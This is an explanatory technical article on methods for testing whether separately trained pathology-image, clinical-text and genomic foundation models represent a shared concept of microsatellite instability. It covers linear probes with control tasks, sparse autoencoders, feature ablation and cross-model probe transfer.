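# Probing for shared disease concepts across image, text and genomic foundation models

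## Three kinds of model and one disease feature

A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks. Medicine has such models for microscope images of tissue, medical text and genomic data. Different groups built most of them, often on data from different patients, and each model represents its inputs in its own way. But a single disease can leave traces in all three kinds of data. A cancer, for example, can show in the tumour's appearance, the pathologist's report and the tumour's genes. Researchers who study shared disease concepts test whether separately trained models represent the same feature. A shared concept is a feature of the disease that researchers can read from two or more such models on matched samples, and that tracks the same biology in each.

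The last condition matters because two models can appear to represent the same disease when both are representing a confounder, another variable that is correlated with the disease. For example, if one hospital treats most of the patients with a certain tumour, both models may be representing the hospital rather than the tumour.

### Foundation models and embeddings

In *AI-Driven Digital Pathology*, Jang and Lee (2025) contrast foundation models with earlier pathology networks, each of which learned one task from labelled examples, such as spotting a particular mutation in stomach cancer. A new task usually meant training a new network, whereas a foundation model learns a general representation that can be used for diagnosis, prognosis and mutation prediction. According to Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, these models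 typically learn by self-supervision, in which the network is trained to restore hidden parts of the raw data, which requires no labels.

The representation is an embedding, a list of numbers that the model computes for one input. Each model produces embeddings of a fixed length. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares medical image and text models whose embeddings range from 512 to 5,376 numbers. One can picture an embedding as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, where nearby points stand for inputs that the model represents as similar. Researchers often freeze the model, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged, and fit a small predictor on the embeddings.

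### What each model takes in

**Tissue images.** A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it with haematoxylin and eosin (which colour cell nuclei purple and most other material pink) and scans it. The scan is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into tiles. Some slides produce tens of thousands of tiles, according to *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data*. In *Atlas 2*, Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 2 billion parameters on tiles from 5.5 million slides. Their method builds partly on self-distillation, in which a "student" network must match the output of a "teacher" network, a running average of the student's earlier versions. Virchow2 and UNI2-h are other current image models.

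**Medical text.** *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a text model trained to fill in masked words in 53.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 50.7 billion came from biomedical papers and abstracts and 2.8 billion from clinical text. The clinical part contains only 283 documents from a dataset of pathology reports, compared with more than 4.6 million notes from two intensive-care and hospital databases. The model probably learned most of what it represents about tumour pathology from the research literature. MedGemma 27B, a larger language model, was trained to predict the next token.

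**Gene expression.** Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA, but cells differ in which genes they use. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and gene expression is the amount of RNA from each gene. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained the current version of Geneformer, an expression model, on about 104 million single human cells (*Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*). They divide each gene's level by its typical level across all the cells, then sort the genes by the result, so each cell becomes an ordered list of up to 4,096 gene names. They hide 15% of the names and train the model to predict them from a vocabulary of 20,271.

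Chen and colleagues excluded malignant cells from this training set because heavy mutation may change what a gene does. This is a drawback for cancer research, although *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Models for Predicting Cancer Outcomes* covers versions of Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT, with cancer-specific pretraining. Arc Institute's *Stack*, another current expression model, was pretrained on 149 million cells. It processes them as a table of cells and genes, so a cell's representation also depends on the other cells in the table. BulkFormer works on bulk samples, in which a laboratory measures the RNA of a whole piece of tissue together. Its second version was trained on more than 500,000 of these samples, according to *Combining BulkFormer and TabPFN to predict post-transplant function from kidney biopsies*.

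**DNA sequence.** The input is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) trained Evo 2 on 9 trillion letters from organisms of every kind, with up to a million letters of context. Evo 2 predicts the next letter, a task that *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares to a language model's prediction of the next word. AlphaGenome, from *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), also takes in a million letters but learned from laboratory measurements. For each stretch of human DNA, it predicts 5,930 "tracks", such as how much RNA a given cell type makes from each position.

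### Microsatellite instability

Microsatellites are stretches of DNA in which a motif of one to six letters repeats many times, as in AAAAAAAA or CACACACA. When a cell copies its DNA, the copying machinery tends to slip on these stretches and add or drop a repeat. Repair proteins, chiefly MLH1, MSH2, MSH6 and PMS2, normally correct these errors. If a tumour loses this repair system, the errors accumulate and its microsatellites differ in length from those in the patient's healthy cells. This is called microsatellite instability (MSI). It occurs in roughly 15% of colorectal cancers and is also fairly common in cancers of the womb lining and stomach. Some patients inherit a faulty repair gene, but more often chemical tags on the DNA (methylation) switch off MLH1 in the tumour. Oncologists test for MSI partly because these tumours often respond to immunotherapy.

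A stained slide shows the effects of MSI but not the DNA changes themselves. Slips inside genes produce abnormal proteins that attract immune cells, so a pathologist often finds many lymphocytes among the tumour cells. Pools of mucus and poorly formed glands are also common. Tumours without MSI can show any of these signs, but the pattern is still informative enough for a model to use. On a public set of colon cancers, a small predictor fitted on frozen Atlas 2 embeddings reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 84.6% to 89.0% for four other image models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour with MSI gets a higher score than a randomly chosen tumour without it, so guessing gives 50%.

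In the same benchmark, Atlas 2 embeddings also predicted mutations in the genes ACVR2A (84.5%) and SETD1B (82.3%) far better than mutations in KRAS (65.3%). ACVR2A and SETD1B both contain repeats that often mutate in tumours with MSI, so the predictors for these two genes are probably largely detecting MSI. A high score for one feature may therefore reflect another feature that tends to occur with it.

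Pathology reports describe MSI in several ways. The pathologist may write "MSI-high", "mismatch repair deficient" or "dMMR", or may only record that the tumour cells have lost the MLH1 and PMS2 proteins. A report on a tumour without MSI often mentions the same proteins and calls them intact, so the presence of a term alone is weak evidence of MSI. Unlike the image, the report usually states the result of a test already done, and a text model may represent that result without representing anything else about the tumour.

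Gene expression carries two traces. RNA from MLH1 is low where methylation has silenced the gene, and RNA from immune response genes tends to be high. The first trace comes from tumour cells and the second from the immune cells around them, and a bulk measurement blends the two. The silencing may be hard to detect in a model such as Geneformer, which ranks genes by expression. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* points out that ranking genes gives little weight to zero expression. A silenced MLH1 is missing from the ranked list, but so are many active genes that single-cell measurement fails to detect.

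The most direct evidence is in the tumour's DNA, which has altered repeat lengths at many places in the genome and an unusually large number of mutations overall. Laboratories identify the altered lengths by comparing the tumour with the patient's normal tissue or with a known baseline.

### Why a reference genome has no patient in it

That comparison is difficult to make with DNA sequence models. A reference genome is a standard human sequence that doesn't belong to any patient. According to *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, DNABERT, an early DNA model, was trained only on this sequence. The Nucleotide Transformer's training data also included 125 million mutations. More varied training data help a model represent human variation, but an embedding still depends only on the letters in the input. If a researcher uses the reference sequence of MLH1 for both a patient with MSI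 and a patient without it, the two embeddings are identical, and no analysis of them can tell the patients apart.

The researcher therefore has to put the patient's own variants into the sequence. With Evo 2 the usual procedure is to score a window of reference DNA, score the same window with one change in it, and take the difference:

Δ = log P(altered window) − log P(reference window)

A strongly negative Δ means the model assigns the altered sequence a much lower probability. *Beyond the Black Box* applies this score to variants of ACVRL1, a gene involved in blood-vessel disease, using windows of 8,192 letters. The scores separated harmful from benign variants with an AUROC of 0.797, although only 13 of the 309 labelled variants were benign. Avsec and colleagues likewise predict a variant's effect with AlphaGenome by comparing its predictions for the altered and reference sequences.

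MSI fits this procedure badly. It leaves many small changes scattered over the genome, most of them in separate windows, so someone has to decide how to combine the windows into one description of the patient. Noll-Walker and Chen (2026), in *Biological Foundation Models for Complex Disease Research and Clinical Translation*, caution that training mainly on reference genomes may limit how well models predict the joint effect of several variants in one person. Methylation adds a further problem because it silences MLH1 without changing the DNA sequence, so even the patient's own MLH1 sequence can look normal in such a tumour.

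### Why number 17 means nothing elsewhere

An image model and a text model may each produce an embedding, or list of numbers, for the same patient. Comparing the 17th number in one list with the 17th in the other would be pointless, because the lists may differ in length and the order and meaning of their entries are by-products of training.

Suppose a model's last step multiplies the embedding z by a weight matrix W. If we replace z with Az, where A is a rotation or any other invertible matrix, and replace W with WA⁻¹, the output stays the same because WA⁻¹Az = Wz, but every number in the embedding may change. Because training scores the output, it does little to favor one version over the other, and the random starting weights strongly influence which one results.

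This happens even between two training runs of the same model. Lu and colleagues cite work in which the coordinates varied from run to run while the angles between embeddings stayed much the same. Stable angles are useful because angles and distances can be compared without matching coordinates, but this stability does not always hold. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained pairs of chest X-ray models that differed only in their random seed. When the training used diagnostic labels, the two models shared only 6% to 10% of an image's nearest neighbours. With other training methods, they shared 41% to 80%.

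### Matching the samples

Any comparison across kinds of data needs paired samples, which are data of each kind from the same source. Researchers can pair data at four levels.

| Level | What is matched | What the match loses |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Slides, reports, expression and DNA from one person | Position in the tumour; samples may come from different pieces of tissue or different dates |
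| Slide | One slide with its report, or with a bulk measurement of nearby tissue | Which part of the slide the words or the measurement refer to |
| Spot | A small patch of tissue with the RNA measured at that position | Individual cells, where a spot covers several; usually also any text |
| Cell | One cell's image with its RNA | Often many of the genes; the wider tissue, unless positions are kept |

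Pairing a whole slide with a whole report hides detail. The report may devote one line to MSI, while the slide yields thousands of tiles, many of them showing normal tissue. *Machine Learning Models for Cancer Research* notes a similar weakness in bulk expression data, which average over all the cells in a sample and lose the rare ones. *Multi-Modal Foundation Models for Computational Pathology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reports on whole slides from captions for single tiles. These captions link words to a specific part of the slide but describe only a fragment of the case.

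Finer pairing has its own drawbacks. Single-cell data are sparse and noisy and vary considerably between laboratory batches, according to *Multi‐omics–driven precision medicine*. The number of pairs can also overstate how much independent data a study has. Noll-Walker and Chen describe ST-Align, a model trained on about a million image and gene-expression pairs from around 600 tissue samples. For a property of the whole tumour, such as MSI, such a dataset offers at most about 600 independent cases, and fewer if some samples are healthy or come from the same patient.

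### Three meanings of "alignment"

Papers in this field use "alignment" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another.

*Do two models share one concept?* Let f(x) be the embedding of a patient's slide and g(y) the embedding of the same patient's report. The models share MSI if researchers can read it from both embeddings and the two readings agree for biological reasons, even if the embedding spaces differ in every other way. Researchers can get these readings with, for example, a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted on the embeddings) or a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits embeddings into separate features).

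*Does a single map join their whole spaces?* This requires one function T such that T(f(x)) lies close to g(y) for patients in general, whatever their disease, which is a much stronger condition. A good map will usually preserve MSI, but a map with a small average error can still lose a feature that accounts for little of the variation between patients.

How well two models appear to agree also depends on the measure. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that two public image models had on average only 9% of a chest X-ray's ten nearest neighbours in common. Yet a linear map between two models' embeddings, fitted on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, let classifiers for 14 chest findings keep 98.7% of their original AUROC when moved from one model to the other. Both models in each pair took in the same images, so the result may not hold between a slide and a report.

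*Does a common space serve all the models?* Here, three or more models each get a map into one coordinate system, where a patient's slide, report, expression profile and DNA should land close together. Li and colleagues use "cross-modal alignment" to mean a training objective that builds such a space. A model trained this way shows that developers can bring the modalities together, but not whether separately trained models already had anything in common. Good maps between every pair of models don't guarantee a common space either, because each pair may share information about different features of the disease.

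## Finding a disease concept inside a single model

To show that two models share a concept of microsatellite instability (MSI), a researcher must first find that concept in each model separately. A linear probe can find it using labelled cases. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but researchers then have to work out what its features represent.

### Linear probes

Take a frozen image model and a set of tumours that a laboratory has tested for MSI. The model computes an embedding for every tile of a slide, and the simplest way to get one embedding z for the whole slide is to average them. A linear probe then estimates the probability of MSI as

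p(MSI) = σ(w · z + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and w · z is the sum of the products of matching entries. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that its outputs best match the labels.

The weight vector w is also a concept direction for MSI in this model's embedding space, because moving an embedding along w raises the score and moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. This direction depends on the patients as well as the model, so if most of the MSI tumours in the data are full of lymphocytes, w will point partly towards lymphocytes.

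The researcher fits the probe on some patients and scores it on others. If they divided the data by tile, tiles from the same tumour would be in both groups, and the probe could score well by recognising that tumour. Dividing by slide can fail in the same way, because some patients have several slides. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz et al., 2026) used 10,484 slides from 8,641 patients. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz et al., 2026) used several scans of the same prostate tissue, made with different scanners and preparation methods. It kept all of a patient's scans together, with 70% of the patients in the training set and 15% each in the validation and test sets.

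AUROC is a better score than accuracy here because MSI is uncommon. A probe that predicted "no MSI" for every colorectal cancer would be right about 85% of the time, but its AUROC would be 50%. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) compares ten pathology models on a public set of colon cancers, where the AUROC for MSI ranged from 81.2% to 89.9%. Further training raised all ten scores, the highest to 92.7%. A model with a mediocre score may therefore still represent MSI, but in a form that a simple predictor can't easily use.

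A high probe score can also mislead, because the probe may be detecting the hospital rather than the disease. *Biological Spatial Priors Regularize Foundation Model Representations for Cross-Site MSI Generalization* (2026) warns that pathology embeddings retain colour and texture that depend on how a site prepares and scans its slides. Splitting by patient doesn't remove this confounder, because the test patients still come from the same hospitals as the training patients. The usual remedy is to test on a hospital that contributed no training data.

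### How much the probe itself can learn

When an embedding has more dimensions than the study has patients, a linear probe can usually fit any set of training labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore need to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself rather than from information in the embedding.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem in a language model by training probes to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only learn the labels by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

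| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer the linear probe. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks most informative. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

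*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the best solution to this control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike natural language. The objection matters more in medicine, which has no obvious equivalent of a word that recurs across the training and test sets, since each patient appears in only one of them. If a researcher shuffles the MSI labels across all patients, the probe should score about 50% on the test set however flexible it is. A score well above that suggests that data have leaked between the two sets.

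The same hospitals recur across samples, so the controls used in a recent study of language models would suit them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a model's internal states help it solve a task. States from early in a chain of reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control assigns each position a random label to measure how well a probe can detect position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

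For MSI, the researcher would shuffle the labels within each hospital. Each hospital would keep its share of MSI cases, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn which hospitals have many. Only the real probe's advantage over this control would count as evidence that the model encodes MSI. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity, meaning a large advantage over the control, as a sign that a model encodes a property. With patient data, that holds only if the control preserves the confounder, because a probe that detects hospitals would easily beat one trained on labels shuffled across the whole study.

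### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of features from the embeddings alone. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, built one called PICASSO for the image model Virchow2. Leaving out constant terms, it has two steps:

c = TopK(W_E z)

ẑ = W_D c

The encoder W_E turns a tile's 1,280-number embedding z into 40,960 feature activations. The TopK sparsity rule keeps the 30 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_D then uses those 30 to rebuild the embedding as ẑ, and training adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared error ‖z − ẑ‖². Each feature has its own column in W_D, and ẑ is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Each column is therefore also a concept direction, although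 it was found without labels.

Without the sparsity rule, the network could copy the embedding through its much larger middle layer and learn nothing useful. The dictionary is larger than the embedding because many researchers think that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once.

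Witte and colleagues use a different sparsity rule. Their encoder sets negative activations to zero, and training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ cⱼ

The second term penalises the total activation, so a feature stays active only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features. Unlike TopK, which fixes the number of active features for every input, this penalty allows more active features for a complicated tile than for a simple one.

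A few features can preserve much of an embedding. In PICASSO, 30 active features explained over 80% of the variance in Virchow2's embeddings, and predictors gave nearly the same outputs from the rebuilt embeddings as from the originals. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten features recovered 87.8% of the original performance on downstream tasks.

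But a dictionary can reconstruct the embeddings well without dividing them in a medically useful way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. Lymphocytes and mucus often occur apart, so a dictionary can give each its own feature. MSI is harder to isolate because it is a property of the whole tumour, and a tile shows only some of its effects. A dictionary trained on tiles may have no MSI feature, just several features that are more common in tumours with MSI.

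### Naming the features

The features in a trained dictionary are numbered but have no names. For PICASSO, two pathologists looked at the tiles that activated a feature most strongly and described what those tiles had in common. For less obvious features, Kim and colleagues raised the activation step by step and used an image generator to generate a tile from each altered embedding. For example, as they raised one feature, the generated tiles filled with lymphocytes.

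Generated images need to be interpreted with some caution. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists to sort real and synthetic images into nine types of colorectal tissue. The synthetic images were optimised to activate a classifier built on the image model UNI. Agreement between the pathologists was 0.75 for the real images and 0.31 for the synthetic ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. PICASSO's generator was trained on real tissue and produces much more natural images, which are easier to identify, but it may also add details that the embedding doesn't contain.

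Features of an expression model are harder to inspect because there is no picture to look at. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) start with a cell that activates a feature and find the most similar cells that don't. They then replace the first cell's expression levels, one gene at a time, with those of the similar cells and record how far the activation falls. An immunologist then reviews the genes with the largest effects, or software compares them with lists of genes known to work together. This is better than listing the most active genes in the cells that activate the feature, since many of those genes have no influence on it.

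### Concepts in pathology models

PICASSO's training data came from more than 11,000 slides of 32 cancer types in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. About 10,000 of its features were each active in more than 0.1% of tiles. The cancers' feature profiles largely followed known biology. Colon and rectal cancers had very similar profiles, while two kidney cancers that arise from different parts of the kidney's filtering tubes did not.

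Kim and colleagues also used the dictionary to find a possible new link between EGFR mutations in lung cancer and "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the space inside a gland. Two of the features that most influenced a predictor of the mutations corresponded to hobnailing. In 530 patients, these features had correlations of 0.189 and 0.330 with the mutation. The stronger correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation, so hobnailing is at most a partial sign of the mutation.

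The evidence for MSI is less clear. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) turns the sparse features behind an MSI classifier into a written description of the tumours and compares it with the signs pathologists already know. In two separate sets of colorectal cancers, the description gave most weight to mucus. It mentioned inflammatory cells only as a minor finding, although the reference description put lymphocytes first, and it left out the solid "medullary" growth pattern. The classifier may rely mostly on mucus, or the method may have missed features that the classifier uses.

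In *Explain Any Pathological Concept*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI, Xu, Hou and Chen (2025) start from structures that a pathologist would recognise, rather than from a dictionary. Software outlines the tissue regions, glands and cells in an image, and each outlined structure counts as a concept. They then calculate each concept's Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when that structure is added to different combinations of the others. Testing every combination on a foundation model would take too long, so they train a small network to approximate the model's predictions from a list of which structures are visible.

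The researchers applied this to UNI, Virchow and CONCH (an image model trained with captions). The task was to tell adenomas (benign growths in the bowel) from normal tissue in 1,545 test images. With only the glands visible, accuracy was 98.2% for CONCH, 87.1% for Virchow and 86.8% for UNI. CONCH's predictions also held up best when the researchers removed glands in order of importance, which suggests that it relied less on any single gland.

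With only the cells visible, accuracy fell to between 2% and 8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so uninformative cells alone can't explain these figures. More likely, an image of cells on a blank background is so unlike real tissue that the models' responses to it mean little. Hiding parts of an image always carries this risk. The method can show which visible structures affect a prediction, but not how the embedding represents them.

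### Concepts in expression models

Claye and colleagues trained dictionaries on embeddings of immune cells from scGPT and scVI, a smaller expression model. For each model, an immunologist assessed 20 dictionary features and 20 numbers from the original embedding, without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret than the numbers, and some matched a cell type or a process such as the secretion of signalling proteins, but neither the immunologist nor the software could interpret nearly half of the features.

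The largest atlas of such features is in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Kendiukhov trained a separate TopK dictionary on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12, with 32 active features per gene position, and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. These totals mostly reflect the chosen dictionary sizes, since nearly all of the 4,608 slots in each Geneformer dictionary came into use.

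To name a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped with gene sets in five databases more than expected by chance. This matched 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's to at least one set. One feature responded to genes for cell division, and another to genes for copying and repairing DNA. A feature like the second would be an obvious place to start looking for MSI.

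The two percentages are not a fair comparison of the models, because the Geneformer dictionaries were trained on a single leukaemia cell line and the scGPT ones on immune, kidney and lung cells. The study also doesn't show how often gene groups formed directly from the expression data would match the databases. Genes that work together tend to be active together, so simple clustering might match them fairly well.

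Kendiukhov also compared the features with the 50 directions along which each Geneformer layer's activations vary most. Only 0.2% of the features lined up with one of these directions, and Kendiukhov suggests that linear probing may therefore underestimate what such models represent. This doesn't quite follow, because a probe is guided by labels and can find a direction that accounts for very little of the variation. The result does show that researchers who keep only the main directions of variation before looking for a concept may discard the concept.

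### Split features and unstable dictionaries

Several features may represent the same concept, so a feature that a pathologist has named "lymphocytes" may be only part of the model's representation of lymphocytes. PICASSO has ten features for lymphocytes and five for folds in the tissue. A researcher who followed only one of the ten would miss many of the lymphocytes.

A feature with a clear name can also fail to respond when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. One known cause is absorption, where a specific feature such as "algebra" takes over cases that a general feature such as "maths" should also cover. Average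 sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased. People usually name features by looking at their strongest examples, which can't reveal this problem because they include only cases where the feature responded.

The features in a dictionary depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same language model and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. TopK dictionaries varied more than those trained with a penalty on total activation. PICASSO, the Geneformer and scGPT atlas, and the dictionaries of Claye and colleagues all use TopK. If a feature found in an image model has no counterpart in a text model, the cause may be chance in training the dictionaries rather than a difference between the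 models.

Features also differ between layers. In Geneformer, only 2% to 3% of one layer's features had a close match in the next layer. Linear probes largely avoid these problems because the researcher specifies the concept with labels, and a probe can combine the features that a concept is split across.

### Removing or amplifying a feature

Both methods show what someone can read from an embedding, but a model or predictor may make no use of it. The embedding may record which scanner made the image, for example, while a predictor of relapse ignores that information. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. If dⱼ is the feature's column in the decoder and cⱼ its activation, they can replace the embedding z with

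z′ = z + (cⱼ′ − cⱼ) dⱼ

Setting the new activation cⱼ′ to zero removes the feature, and setting it above cⱼ amplifies the feature. Researchers then pass z′ to the predictor and compare the result with the original prediction. They also need to change other features for comparison, since almost any large enough change will affect the output.

Kim and colleagues used this approach on a predictor that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. Removing the five most influential features changed the prediction from tumour to normal in more than 80% of 1,000 images.

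The researchers also set up a test in which they knew the classifier would learn the wrong thing. Tissue sometimes folds when a technician places it on the glass slide, and these folds have nothing to do with cancer. The researchers trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds appeared mainly in normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds appeared mainly in tumours. The classifier found 99.0% of tumours in data like the training set, but only 61.2% in the reversed data. When the researchers set the fold features to zero, without retraining the classifier, it found 95.0% of tumours in the reversed data. This is strong evidence that the classifier had been using the folds and that the dictionary had separated them fairly cleanly from the signs of cancer.

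Scanner effects seem to be spread over many features, unlike a visible fold, which makes them harder to remove. Witte and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell two scanners apart, found the dictionary features it relied on most, and removed them before predicting relapse in prostate cancer. On the two scanners used to train the dictionary, removing 256 features raised the average AUROC from 69.3% to 69.6%. On tissue prepared in unfamiliar ways, removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features worked best, but it raised the average only from 61.4% with the original embeddings to 62.2%.

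To test the opposite change, amplification, Qin and colleagues added features associated with a target diagnosis to selected tiles, generated new images from the altered embeddings, and ran the classifier again. In one tissue region, raising a feature to 40% of full strength moved the predicted probability of the target class from 0.021 to 0.999. Going from 40% to 100% nearly tripled the feature's activation but barely changed the prediction. Results for whole slides varied more. After the researchers edited about 6% of the tiles, the classifier labelled normal colon tissue as cancer. For head and neck tumours without human papillomavirus, the predicted probability that the virus was present reached only about 0.7 after they had edited every tile.

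Such experiments show what affects a model's predictions, which may differ from what happens in a patient. When Kim and colleagues amplified the ten lymphocyte features in images of breast cancer, a survival model predicted lower risk. They describe this as simulating a therapy that gives patients more tumour-fighting lymphocytes. The survival model had learned that patients with many lymphocytes tend to do better, but this association doesn't show that adding lymphocytes would help a patient who has few.

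Kendiukhov's atlas tests causation both inside the model and inside the cell. For the first, Kendiukhov removed 50 Geneformer features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each gene. The typical feature affected the genes in its named set 2.36 times as much as other genes, so Geneformer seems to use these features for roughly what their names suggest. The same test on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, which is essentially no preference. That result is weak evidence about scGPT, because the original expression levels had not been saved and Kendiukhov had to enter the same value for every gene.

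The second test used cells in which scientists had reduced the activity of one of 100 genes. Of these genes, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer represented this regulation, reducing a transcription factor should change the features for the genes it controls. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. With a dictionary trained on a wider range of cells, the number rose to 5, none of which were among the original 3.

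Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. The two sets of successes do not overlap, which makes them look like chance. However, the test may have missed real effects because it used only 20 cells per gene and an incomplete list of known targets, and each change in a gene affected only two or three features on average. For MSI, a feature in an expression model might therefore combine low MLH1 with high immune activity because the two often occur together, even if the model represents nothing about how losing MLH1 leads to the immune response.

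## Testing whether two models carry the same concept

Suppose a researcher can predict microsatellite instability (MSI) from an image model's embeddings of tumour slides and from a text model's embeddings of the matching pathology reports. Both predictions may be accurate but depend on different evidence, such as lymphocytes in the slide and a test result in the report. With paired samples, the researcher can compare the two models in three ways.

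| Test | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Probe correlation | Pairs with MSI labels | The correlation between the two models' MSI scores for the same patients |
| Probe transfer | Many unlabelled pairs, and some labelled patients | The AUROC of one model's probe on the other model's embeddings |
| Feature matching | Unlabelled pairs, and a sparse autoencoder for each model | The best match in one model for each feature of the other |

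### Correlating two probes

The researcher splits the patients into a training set and a test set, using the same split for both models, and fits a linear probe for MSI in each model on the training patients. If f(x) and g(y) are again the embeddings of a patient's slide and report, the patient's two scores are

s_A = w_A · f(x) + b_A

s_B = w_B · g(y) + b_B

The output is the correlation between s_A and s_B across the test patients. Raw scores work better here than probabilities, which bunch up near 0 and 1 and hide differences between confident predictions.

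This correlation will usually be positive, because both probes learned from the same labels. For example, if 15% of the tumours have MSI and score an average of two within-group standard deviations higher than the others in both models, each probe has an AUROC of about 92%. If the two scores are unrelated among tumours with the same MSI status, the gap between the groups adds 0.15 × 0.85 × 2 × 2 = 0.51 to the covariance of the scores and to the variance of each. The correlation across all patients is then 0.51/1.51 = 0.34, which could have been predicted from the two AUROCs and the share of tumours with MSI.

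The researcher can calculate the correlation separately for tumours with and without MSI to find out whether the models agree on anything finer than MSI status. A positive correlation within both groups means that the models tend to rank tumours of the same status in the same order, perhaps because both represent the strength of the immune response. A correlation near zero is harder to interpret. If every report on an MSI tumour only states the test result, the text scores will barely vary within that group, so there will be little variation for the image scores to correlate with. Both models could also represent MSI accurately as a yes-or-no property without sharing any finer gradation.

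Noise also lowers the correlation, especially when the two samples come from different pieces of the tumour. The usual correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_A × R_B)

where R is a model's reliability, the correlation between two independent readings of the same patient, for example from two slides. If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, even perfect agreement would show up as a correlation of only 0.63.

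### Carrying a probe from one model to the other

From here on, let x and y stand for the embeddings themselves, x from model A (images) and y from model B (text). The researcher takes pairs without MSI labels and finds the matrix M and constant c that minimise

Σ ‖yᵢ − Mxᵢ − c‖²

Next, the researcher fits an MSI probe w on labelled reports in model B. To score a new slide, they use M to map its embedding x into model B's space and apply the probe, which gives w · Mx (plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking). They can then compare the AUROC of these scores on test patients with that of a probe fitted directly on model A.

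If the mapped and direct scores are about equal, the map has preserved the MSI information that a linear probe can find in model A. If the direct probe does much better, model A represents MSI but the map fails to carry it onto model B's concept direction. If even the direct probe scores about 50%, the test can't show whether the models share the concept, because the probe found no MSI information in model A to transfer.

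Transferred and direct probes should be compared by how far their AUROCs exceed the 50% expected from guessing. If a direct probe scores 90% and a transferred probe scores 70%, the transferred probe has kept half of the direct probe's advantage over chance, since (70 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.5. Dividing the raw scores would give 78%. It also helps to test the transfer without the map, to confirm that the map is necessary. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues moved classifiers without a map between chest X-ray models with embeddings of equal length, the average AUROC was 50.6%.

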